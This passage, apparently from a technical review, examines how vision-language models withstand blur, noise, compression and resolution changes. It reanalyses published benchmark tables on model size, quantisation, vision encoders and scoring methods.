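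Kim and Moon also applied blur, compression, noise and grey rectangles that hid parts of the image. Their published analysis focuses on how well models predicted their own accuracy losses, so it doesn't establish whether proprietary or open-weight models lost less accuracy. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses better than most open-weight models did. Kim and Moon used the average loss of other open-weight models as a baseline prediction. The two proprietary models' predictions were 2 and 3 points less accurate than this baseline, while those of the open-weight models were 15 points less accurate on average. A model that predicts it will make errors on a blurred image could request a clearer one.

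These tests leave out several of the strongest models. *MarrBench* (2026) compares Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on classic vision tasks, such as tracing outlines and separating the blocks of a printed page. Gemini scored 65.2 and the other two scored 60.2 each. All ten models in the test did worse on real photographs than on generated images, but the tasks also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of image quality.

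No broad corruption suite appears to include any of these three flagships. The evidence on the newest models is mostly about small text. Vohra and Xu, for example, tested how large letters must be for GPT-6.1 Sol to read them. In Tang and Shin's video frames, the small open-weight Hawkeye 8B read small text better than GPT-6 Astra, but it had been trained on the same kind of frames. Little is known about how well the flagships count, recognise objects or read charts under blur and noise.

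### What testing through an interface can hide

Testers who download an open-weight model control how it receives images and produces answers, but they control only some of this when they use a proprietary model through its maker's service. Small differences in these settings can look like differences in robustness.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, compared three proprietary and four open-weight models under blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation. The table gives the results of five of them on chemistry questions from ScienceQA:

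| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% |

Rehman and Shafique find the two open-weight models the most robust. However, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean images in a second chemistry set. That set appears to have 46 questions, judging from its scores. Guessing one of four options would get about 11 right, or fewer if many answers require more than one letter. Rehman and Shafique got the same result in repeated runs and argue that it doesn't necessarily mean the test is faulty.

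Rehman and Shafique's other results make an error in collecting the answers more likely. On the same 46 chemistry questions, Claude scored 13.6% on average after they removed parts of the images, which should not have made the questions easier. On ScienceQA, its score rose from 58.5% with whole images to 68.7% with parts missing. They limited the length of every model's output and looked for an option letter, so a model that explained its reasoning first might have reached the limit before giving one. Their robustness index also divides by clean accuracy, so it is undefined when that accuracy is zero, yet they report 0.298 for Claude on this set.

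Gemini 3.5 Flash's results are doubtful for a different reason. It was probably tested on a different sample of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. The other models' percentages are consistent with 94 questions on ScienceQA and 540 on MathVista, a set of visual maths questions. No whole number of correct answers out of those totals gives Gemini's scores of 58.00% and 32.00% on uncorrupted images.

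Limits on image size can also distort comparisons between models. Kim and Moon capped images at 1.2 megapixels for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.9 for the GPT and Gemini models. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has 8.3 megapixels, and halving each side leaves 2.1. Both versions exceed Haiku's cap, so Haiku would receive almost the same image twice and seem unaffected by the lower resolution. For the smaller version, a GPT model would receive only a quarter of the original pixels. To compare models fairly, a tester could start with clean images already below the smallest cap.

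The amount of reasoning also differs between models. Kim and Moon turned reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra but could only set it to the minimum for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a separate test of the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning raised accuracy on visual maths from 78% to 90%. Reasoning can therefore change the clean-image score that a study uses as its baseline. Saxena and colleagues also found much larger worst-case losses on expert questions for models that reasoned before answering.

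Stronger language models may also answer more questions without using the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a large language model with an added vision encoder, answered 62.9% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images and 41.9% without them. The nine smaller models in VLM-RobustBench averaged 24% without images. Removing the images lowers GLM-5.3's score by 21 points, so its retention could not fall much below 67% unless damaged images lowered its score more than missing ones.

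Studies differ in how they score refusals and unreadable answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and gives no usable answer to the other 10. Its accuracy is 70% if those 10 count as wrong and 78% if they count as missing. Counting them as missing can make a model that declines the most damaged images look more robust than one that tries to answer. Kang and colleagues count such answers as missing when they calculate accuracy, but as wrong when they test whether differences are significant. Kim and Moon count an image that is too small for a service to accept as a wrong answer, which can make that service's model look less robust.

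Proprietary models may lead only because they are larger, which is hard to check because their makers rarely publish model sizes. R-Bench compared GPT-4o with open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. Tang and Shin's test of reading text from video included larger open-weight models, and two of them, Qwen3-VL-235B and Kimi K2.6, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Kim and Moon requested GPT-5-mini by a dated version, but they requested GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by undated names, which might later refer to different models. If a model changed between the clean and corrupted tests, the change would look like an effect of the corruption. Testers can guard against this by mixing clean and corrupted images in the same run and repeating some clean questions at the end. The repeats would also show how often the model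 changes its answer when the image stays the same.

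## Model size, quantisation and the vision encoder

Makers of open-weight models publish the models' sizes and often release several sizes of the same model, which lets researchers test directly whether larger models withstand corruption better. Size is the number of parameters, or weights; a 4B model has about four billion. Models in one family usually share much of their training data and image processing, so comparing a 4B model with a 14B model from the same family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different makers.

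### General images

VLM-RobustBench covers three families with more than one size. The table shows their results on MMBench, its set of mostly perceptual questions. The reference model for mean corruption error is Gemma-3-12B, which therefore scores 100. The clean error ratio compares each model's errors with Gemma's on clean images. That ratio and the average points lost are calculated from other published figures:

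| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Clean error ratio | Average points lost | Points lost, strong elastic warping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 77.5 | 79 | 1.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 70.8 | 67 | 2.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 62.9 | 63 | 1.7 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 98.3 | 93 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 81.2 | 74 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
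| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 92.0 | 91 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 79.2 | 78 | 2.4 | 23.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 78.2 | 79 | 2.1 | 25.6 |

Mean corruption error falls steadily with size in Qwen3-VL, but in InternVL3.5 it is lowest for the 8B model. Most of this pattern is already present with clean images. Mean corruption error counts every wrong answer, including those to questions the model also got wrong with the clean image, and for all eight models it is within about seven points of the clean error ratio. InternVL3.5-14B scores worse than the 8B model mainly because it made more mistakes on clean images.

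The average points lost show almost the opposite pattern, falling with model size in InternVL3.5 but following no steady trend in Qwen3-VL. Saxena and colleagues fitted a line to each family and estimated that ten times as many parameters would reduce the average loss by 1.4 points in InternVL3.5 and 0.4 in Qwen3-VL. Each line is based on only three models, and the Qwen3-VL line explains just 17% of the variation between its models.

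Even the larger estimate is small compared with the damage from the worst corruptions. Strong elastic warping lowered every model's score by 23 to 29 points, and the 8B model lost the most in all three families. The margin of error for a loss of this size is about three points, so the ranking of model sizes may be due to chance.

Model size can refer to total parameters or to the parameters active for each token, and the two differ widely in Qwen3-VL-30B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router network chooses a few of many blocks to process each token. The computer has to store all 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, fewer than the 4B model uses. Ordered from fewest to most active parameters, the three Qwen3-VL models have mean corruption errors of 62.9, 77.5 and 70.8, so the error no longer falls steadily as size increases.

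On the expert questions of MMMU-Pro, image corruption lowered the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by about two points on average, while the smallest, the 4B model, lost none. The largest model also gained more from having the image, 17.0 points against 7.1, so it had more accuracy to lose. It still answered more questions correctly on corrupted images, about 39% against 32%.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on some types of question when the images are clean. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions and found 13 question categories in which this happened in more than one family. If a large model scores below a smaller one on blurred images in one category, researchers therefore need to check whether it also scored lower on the clean ones.

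### Documents and charts

OCR-Robust, the test of reading and reasoning, covers a wider range of sizes. The first column of numbers is for its text set and the other four are for its structured set of charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The last column is calculated from clean accuracy and worst-case retention:

| Model | Text, worst-case retention | Structured, clean accuracy | Structured, average retention | Structured, worst-case retention | Structured, accuracy in worst setting |
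|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.788 | 49.7% | 0.841 | 0.555 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.770 | 49.4% | 0.921 | 0.632 | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.826 | 57.3% | 0.928 | 0.640 | 36.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.796 | 51.5% | 0.905 | 0.647 | 33.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.835 | 56.7% | 0.892 | 0.631 | 35.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.838 | 55.5% | 0.912 | 0.738 | 40.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.794 | 61.5% | 0.941 | 0.650 | 40.0% |

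Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust, because InternVL3.5-14B had higher worst-case retention than the 38B model on both sets. On the structured set, the 38B model fell from 203 to 132 correct answers out of 330, and the 14B model fell from 183 to 135. The 14B model lost fewer answers, but the two models were almost equally accurate in their worst settings.

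The 38B model did better under most of the other corruptions. It had the highest average retention in the table on the structured set and also had higher clean accuracy, so its accuracy across the 15 settings was roughly seven percentage points higher. A developer who expects a mixture of mild problems would probably prefer it, but one who cares only about the worst setting has little reason to pay for it.

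Size helped Qwen3-VL more clearly. Between the 4B and 32B models, accuracy in the worst setting rose 9 points on the structured set and 21 points, from 39% to 60%, on the text set. Most of the gain on the text set came from better clean accuracy, which rose 23 points, while worst-case retention rose only from 0.788 to 0.826. On the structured set, retention improved between 4B and 8B but hardly at all between 8B and 32B.

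### The same encoder behind different language models

A likely reason for these small effects is that developers often enlarge the language model and leave the vision encoder almost unchanged. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (Anvekar, Bardoliya et al., 2025) describes this as the usual practice and cites Qwen2.5-VL, whose 3B, 7B and 72B models have nearly identical encoders. If blur leaves a digit's strokes out of the encoder's output, a larger language model cannot read the digit either and can only make a better guess from context.

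This explanation predicts that models in a family will lose similar amounts when a corruption destroys detail, and that families with different encoders will lose different amounts. It applies only where the sizes really do share an encoder, so a family that gives its largest model a larger encoder would be an exception. The table shows the average points that each family lost on MMBench under strong corruptions:

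| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | InternVL3.5 | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shot noise (grain) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Shrinking the image | 4.9 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Solarising | 9.0 | 8.5 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| Elastic warping | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.3 | 23.4 |

Model families differed most under noise and pixelation. InternVL3.5 lost more than twice as many points as Qwen3-VL under both pixelation and strong shot noise, as did Gemma under strong shot noise. For pixelation, family mattered much more than model size. The three sizes of InternVL3.5 lost almost the same amount: 13.0 points for 4B, 12.7 for 8B and 13.2 for 14B.

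The results fit the shared-encoder explanation, but models in a family have other things in common. For example, Qwen3-VL may have been trained on more noisy photographs, or its image processing may preserve more detail. Only one Gemma model was tested, so its results may not hold for other sizes. Elastic warping reduced all four families' performance by about the same amount, so differences between their encoders seem to matter much less for that corruption.

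### Matching faces and words

Anvekar and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 on pictures of celebrity faces and printed words. They applied 15 pixel-level corruptions, such as blur and noise, to each picture. They also used an image generator to make 15 stylised versions of each, which keep the layout but change the appearance much more than ordinary corruptions do.

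In the matching task, a model sees one picture and must find the same person or word among four others. Two of the wrong options are close look-alikes, such as a word with one letter changed, and the third comes from the other set. Guessing gets 25% right. The table shows the results:

| Model | Faces, clean | Faces, pixel changes | Faces, stylised | Words, clean | Words, pixel changes | Words, stylised |
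|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 21.0% | 25.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2% | 80.5% | 10.0% | 75.0% | 76.3% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.5% | 65.1% | 31.6% | 56.0% | 64.1% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.8% | 30.1% | 25.7% | 23.0% | 27.7% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.4% | 68.0% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.2% | 84.4% | 43.2% | 96.0% | 93.2% | 32.1% |
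| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% | 13.0% | 19.1% | 26.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 27.7% | 40.7% | 26.7% | 34.0% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

Pixel changes did little harm to any model. The largest loss was 4.1 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on faces, and most scores rose. The smallest model in each family scored near or below chance before the changes, so its stable score isn't evidence of robustness.

The rises are suspicious because the clean version presumably asks the model to match a picture with an identical copy, which should be easier than matching it with a blurred one. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 13.6 points higher with the altered pictures. The clean scores are consistent with test sets of only 101 faces and 100 words, so each has a margin of error of up to ten points. Some models may also have had trouble following the instructions, which would explain scores below 25%.

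The stylised pictures caused much larger losses. Most models fell to near chance, while people still scored 89% on faces and 84% on words. Gemma's accuracy on stylised faces rose with size, from 25.7% to 43.2%, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell to 10.0% at 7B before rising to 31.6% at 72B. Anvekar and colleagues conclude that enlarging the language model without adapting the encoder leaves models fragile when the style of an image changes.

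Another of their tasks shows how a small model can appear robust despite poor visual perception. Each model received a face with boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth and had to box the same features in an altered version. On stylised faces, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 85.3%, against 16.5% for the 7B model and 39.7% for the 72B model. Because stylising keeps the layout, a model could do well by copying the original coordinates. The 3B model may have done this, while the larger models predicted new coordinates from the altered picture and got them wrong.

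Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on clean faces rose by 45 points between 3B and 7B while the encoder stayed nearly the same, so the language model or its training must affect how well the whole system uses the encoder's output. These results don't show that a better encoder would reduce the losses under corruption. To test that, researchers would have to pair the same language model with different encoders and train each pair on the same data.

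### Native resolution and tiles

Families also differ in how they handle images of different sizes. A native-resolution model, such as Qwen2.5-VL, encodes an image at roughly its original size, so a larger image produces more visual tokens. A tiled model, such as InternVL2.5, cuts a large image into tiles and encodes each one separately, along with a thumbnail of the whole image. Some older designs resize every image to one fixed size.

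*Res-Bench* compared these designs by showing each model the same questions with images at 12 sizes. It measures instability by adding up every change in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, whether up or down. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, adds up only the falls in accuracy as the image grew larger:

| Model | Processing | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | Sum of all changes | Sum of falls |
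|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 36.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 36.9% | 57.3% | 22.6 points | 1.1 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiled | 42.0% | 53.8% | 15.9 points | 2.1 points |
| InternVL2.5 | Tiled | 40.3% | 55.6% | 17.0 points | 0.9 points |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Tiled | 36.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 points | 0 points |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed | 33.3% | 40.4% | 10.9 points | 1.9 points |

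*Res-Bench* concludes that native-resolution models reach higher peak accuracy than tiled models but are less robust to changes in image size. This result is partly due to the instability score, which counts steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o-2.6's accuracy never fell as image size increased, yet its entire 22.2-point gain counts as instability. mPLUG-Owl3 has the lowest instability score mainly because it gained little from larger images, and *Res-Bench* also warns that such a small gain is not a sign of robustness.

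The contrast between tiled and native-resolution models is weaker if only the falls are counted. LLaVA-OneVision, which is tiled, had more unexpected falls than Kimi-VL, which uses native resolution. There is some evidence that tiled models do better on very small images, where LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2.5 scored at least three points higher than both native-resolution models. But MiniCPM-o-2.6 did not share this advantage, and the models also differ in their language models and training data.

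One possible reason is that a native-resolution model receives very few visual tokens from a small image. Qwen3-VL uses about one token per 32 by 32 pixels, so a square image 112 pixels wide would produce only about a dozen. *Res-Bench* tested the effect of token count on Qwen2.5-VL by adding a blank border around small images, which increases the number of tokens without adding information.

Adding a blank border to extend a 448-pixel image to 896 pixels raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%, but extending a 224-pixel image to 448 pixels raised it by only 0.3 points. Super-resolution, which enlarges an image and tries to restore its missing detail, raised accuracy on the 224-pixel images by 2.8 points. On the 448-pixel images it reached 55.8%, 0.5 points above the border. The original 896-pixel images gave 59.8%, so neither method recovered most of the accuracy lost at 448 pixels.

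The newer families show the opposite order. Shrinking images heavily lowered Qwen3-VL's MMBench score by 4.9 points and InternVL3.5's by 9.7, although the number of visual tokens depends much more on image size in the Qwen family. MMBench relies less on small text than *Res-Bench* does, and both families have changed since the earlier test. Whether a model uses tiles or native resolution is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle small images.

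### Storing the weights with fewer bits

People who run models on a phone or a home computer often save memory by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory with 16 bits per weight and about 4.5 gigabytes with 4 bits. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest one. These small rounding errors could add to the errors from a corrupted image.

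Visual tokens may be especially vulnerable to quantisation. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a finding by Bhatnagar and colleagues that visual tokens vary more than text tokens, which makes some layers highly sensitive to quantisation below 4 bits. The paper itself compares the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a 16-bit model with about one fifteenth as many parameters.

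These two models differ in size, precision and design, so the study also tested 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Comparing the two 7B versions isolates precision, and comparing the two 16-bit Qwen models isolates size. All four answered questions about or captioned the same 100 images, first clean and then with a mild Gaussian blur (σ = 2 pixels):

| Model | Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Blurred accuracy |
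|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |

In *Edge Reliability Gap*, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the 7B model were equally accurate on blurred images. The paper concludes that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur, because the 4-bit version lost three points and the 16-bit version lost none. But the 4-bit version started three points higher only because the study used images on which it and SmolVLM2-500M had both answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably borderline, and almost any change to the image could have made a few of them wrong.

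The selection affects the size comparison less, because neither 16-bit Qwen model was used for it. The 3B model lost four points and the 7B model none, which suggests that the larger model is more robust, but the difference is only four answers. SmolVLM2-500M, the smallest model, lost fewer points than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which suggests the opposite. Its low loss may again be an effect of the selection, which gave it a perfect clean score on images that were easy for it.

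Lenient scoring may also have hidden some damage. About 70% of the images eligible for the blur test came from the captioning set, where a caption counted as correct if it shared at least one content word with the reference. A model could miss most of a blurred scene and still pass by naming one object from the reference caption. The study therefore gives almost no evidence that quantisation harms robustness, but it can't rule out a substantial effect.

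A better test would choose the images without looking at any model's answers and compare two model sizes at both precisions. It would also need many more than 100 images, because a three-point loss here had a 95% confidence interval from zero to seven points. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) examines size and quantisation together under image degradation, but it focuses on uncertainty and asks models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Such ratings could show whether a small or quantised model can at least warn users about a poor image.

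### Does the encoder lose the information, or does the model misread it?

If the vision encoder loses the details in a corrupted image, developers need a better encoder or must train the existing one on degraded images. If the details survive in an unfamiliar form, retraining the part that passes them to the language model may be enough. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* examines this with four language models and nine sets of questions.

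The study replaces each model's own encoder with DINOv3. A small network, called the readout, converts DINOv3's vectors into visual tokens for the language model. The study first trains the readout on clean images only. It then tests two repairs, separately and together: a recovery module meant to move a corrupted image's vectors back towards their clean values, and further training of the readout on both clean and corrupted images. The encoder and language model stay fixed.

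The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on GQA and on TallyQA, a set of counting questions. The scores average results on clean and corrupted images:

| Recovery module | Readout | GQA | TallyQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No | Trained on clean images | 58.99% | 54.00% |
| Yes | Trained on clean images | 58.82% | 49.01% |
| No | Trained further | 59.74% | 55.29% |
| Yes | Trained further | 59.67% | 54.74% |

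On its own, the recovery module worsened scores, especially for counting. With the module in use, further training of the readout improved the score in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. After that training, adding the module helped in only 10 of the 36, so the simplest repair, further training without recovery, usually did at least as well as both together.

There are two problems with taking this as evidence that the details survive and the readout was misreading them. First, the recovery module often failed to recover anything. On a sample of GQA images, it increased the average squared difference from the clean vectors about twelvefold. Its poor results therefore show little about what would happen if the vectors did become cleaner.

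A second recovery module, trained on a broader collection of images, moved vectors in the right direction but reduced their error by only about 3% on a separate set of photographs. With the original readout, it slightly improved two of seven scores and lowered the other five. A repair this small would be unlikely to restore much accuracy, even if the encoder caused most of the damage.

The second problem is that extra training can help for reasons unrelated to corruption. In the study, training the readout for just as long on only clean images that had passed through the recovery module raised LLaVA-1.5's GQA score by 0.53 points, compared with 0.85 when the training also included corrupted images. More than half of the improvement therefore required no corrupted images.

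The blur results also suggest a general improvement more than a gain in robustness. Without the recovery module, further training raised LLaVA-1.5's GQA accuracy from 59.8% to 61.0% under medium blur and from 55.3% to 56.1% under strong blur, so the gap between the two levels did not shrink. With the module, the gap narrowed from 5.1 points to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

The replacement encoder limits how far these findings apply to ordinary models. LLaVA-1.5 scored about 10% on TextVQA with DINOv3, while Usama and colleagues reported 57.5% for the normal model. The scoring rules differ, but the gap is so large that the altered model must have lost most of its ability to read. Its results therefore cannot show whether a normal model's encoder preserves blurred text.

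It therefore remains unclear where the damage becomes irreversible. Piórczyński and colleagues' experiments indicate that it passes through the visual tokens, but they don't show how much a better-trained language model could still extract from those tokens. Researchers could find out by repeating Chandhok and colleagues' classifier test on current models, using small details such as blurred digits. If a strong classifier failed on digits that people could still read, the encoder would be the more likely cause, and enlarging the language model would probably not help.

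## Whether robustness follows general capability

A model's size predicts its robustness poorly, but size is only a rough guide to ability. Accuracy on clean images measures ability more directly, and several studies report it for enough models to compare with robustness. The rank correlations below are new calculations from those studies' published scores and do not appear in the papers.

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one reverses the other. For n models, it is

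ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Tied models share the average of their positions.

### More correct answers and larger losses

MLLM-IC, the benchmark with 40 corruption types, provides a simple case. The table shows the scores of 11 models on its 1,700-question version, from *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

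| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 73.2% | 6.5 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 71.9% | 6.8 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62.2% | 8.3 | 88% |
| TransCore-M | 70.2% | 66.3% | 3.9 | 94% |
| HoneyBee | 70.1% | 65.3% | 4.8 | 93% |
| InfMLLM | 67.7% | 63.2% | 4.5 | 93% |
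| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.6% | 62.7% | 3.9 | 94% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 65.9% | 58.9% | 7.0 | 89% |
| Otter | 44.9% | 41.6% | 3.3 | 93% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 | 102% |

Models that are more accurate on clean images mostly stay ahead on corrupted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two orderings. The only change in order is that GPT-4o falls from fourth place to eighth, and the four models it drops behind each move up one. The more accurate models also tend to lose more points, with a correlation of 0.62 between clean accuracy and points lost.

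GPT-4o is the clearest exception to the first half of that pattern. It beat LLaVA-1.5 by 3.9 points on clean images but scored half a point below it on corrupted ones. Most of the difference comes from blur, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.9 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 8.5, and from covering parts of the image, which lowered them by 7.5 and 2.0. Noise lowered both scores by about 6.5 points. The paper doesn't explain the contrast. If GPT-4o declined to answer some questions about blurred pictures, as GPT-4V did in the counting tests, those refusals would add to its losses.

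The 0.62 is much less certain than the 0.91. If the 11 models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.89. Leaving out MiniGPT-4 lowers the figure to 0.49, while leaving out mPLUG-Owl2 instead raises it to 0.86. Only seven questions separate GPT-4o, TransCore-M and HoneyBee on clean images, so some of the ranks depend on very few answers.

In older studies, the link between capability and robustness also depended on whether robustness was measured by accuracy on corrupted data or by how much accuracy was lost. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) found that LLaVA-13B was the most accurate model and made the fewest errors under most corruptions, but the older, less accurate ViLT lost the smallest share of its accuracy. *MultiBench* (2021) compared methods for combining several kinds of data, such as images, sound and text.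 Accuracy on clean data correlated slightly positively with accuracy on imperfect data, but slightly negatively with robustness adjusted for each method's starting accuracy.

### The same error rate can produce a larger loss

A model with more correct answers has more answers that corruption can spoil, and fewer wrong ones that a lucky change can repair. To see how much this matters, let c be clean accuracy, a the share of correct answers that corruption turns wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it turns right. Then

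points lost = c × a − (1 − c) × b

Sui and colleagues chose the 849 questions in their test, Bench-C, from a pool of 4,000. They wanted to cover varied subjects and include questions on which three small models readily changed their answers when the images were corrupted. Over all 13 models and all settings, corruption turned 23.2% of the correct answers wrong and 10.0% of the wrong answers right.

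Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest loss, 11.5 points. If corruption had changed its answers at the average rates, it would have lost 12.1 points, so by this standard it was slightly more robust than average. Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy, 35.2%, and one of the smallest losses, 4.1 points. At the average rates, it would have lost only 1.7 points, so it was less robust than average.

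Correcting for guessing has a similar effect on retention. The table compares clean accuracy with four robustness scores. The last row assumes a chance level of 25% and leaves MiniGPT-4 out of the MLLM-IC figure, because its clean score is too close to chance:

| Score compared with clean accuracy | MLLM-IC, 11 models | Bench-C, 13 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.91 | 0.98 |
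| Points lost | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Retention | −0.47 | −0.57 |
| Retention of accuracy above chance | 0.02 | 0.45 |

More capable models look less robust in both tests on plain retention, which overstates the robustness of weak models because it counts their lucky guesses. After the correction, the relationship disappears in MLLM-IC and reverses in Bench-C. Leaving out MiniGPT-4 accounts for some of the change in MLLM-IC, but plain retention still correlates with capability at −0.30 without it.

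The chance level in Bench-C is uncertain because its questions come from six sources and may have different numbers of options. If it is 20%, the last correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.28. With only 13 models, even 0.45 is compatible with no relationship. These results are weak evidence that better models are more robust, but they undermine the claim that capability makes a model fragile.

The choice of questions also limits Bench-C, because it raised the share about charts, maps and web pages and lowered the share about general scenes. Capable models would probably lose less on an ordinary mix of questions.

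### Right answers with less support

Accuracy depends only on which option a model chooses. Sui and colleagues also measured the gap between the model's confidence in that option and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 90% confidence has a gap of 0.1. If blur reduces the confidence to 60%, the gap grows to 0.4 even though the answer is still correct.

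Mild corruption can raise accuracy while making confidence less reliable, because a few wrong answers become right and a larger number of correct answers stay correct but lose support. Across all severities, 39.9% of answers were right both before and after corruption, and their average gap grew slightly, by 0.019. Another 12.0% went from right to wrong, and 4.8% went from wrong to right.

The changes in the gap also show how confident the models were when their answers changed. When an answer goes from right to wrong, the gap rises by the sum of the two confidences minus 1. The average rise was 0.679, so confidence before and after the change averaged 84%. For answers that went from wrong to right, the average was 76%. The models were therefore not typically near a tie between two options when noise changed their answers, even on questions chosen because their answers change easily. Sui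 and colleagues warn that these confidences are not calibrated probabilities, so a model with 84% confidence would not necessarily be right 84% of the time.

The Robustness Alignment Score combines the change in the gap with the change in uncertainty, and a lower score means less reliable confidence. It correlates with clean accuracy at −0.78, and Qwen2.5-VL has the worst score. But a confident correct answer can lose much more confidence than a hesitant wrong one, so the score also penalises models that start with more correct answers.

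The score can also show a deterioration when the answer improves. Suppose a model chooses a wrong option with 34% confidence on the clean image and the right one with 34% confidence on the corrupted image. The gap grows from 0.34 to 0.66. A developer who wants to know when to trust a model would learn more from its error rate at each level of confidence, reported separately for clean and corrupted images.

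### A trade-off in recognising fonts

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading ≠ Seeing* that capability has a drawback. Their benchmark, FontBench, tests whether models can identify the font family, size, style (such as bold or italic) and colour of a short text in an image. It has 1,000 four-option questions on 250 computer-generated images, with text in four writing systems. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of 15 models on clean images, with 66.7%.

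Zhou and colleagues then tested three of the models with noise, blur, JPEG compression and rotation. Gemini 3 Flash lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under compression, while Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% throughout. They call this a "capability-fragility trade-off" and suggest that the better model relies on fine details of the letters, which blur destroys, while the weaker one relies on coarser features that survive.

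A floor effect explains most of the contrast without any such trade-off. Recognition of colour stayed above 90% even in badly damaged images, and colour accounts for a quarter of the questions. A model that names every colour correctly and guesses everything else would score

(100 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 43.75%

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.1% on clean images, only about seven points above the floor of roughly 44%, so it could not have lost 17 points unless it also stopped recognising colours. Gemini scored 23 points above the floor. A 17.3-point loss would leave it at about 49%, which is within Qwen's range.

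The two models' losses are much more similar when measured as a share of their margin above the floor. Gemini lost about 75% of its margin under blur, and Qwen would have lost about 70% if it had fallen to 46%, the bottom of its range. The results fit the idea that Gemini uses fine detail, but they are little evidence that Qwen had a more robust way of recognising fonts. On clean images, Qwen recognised the style in 28.8% of cases and the family in 36.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

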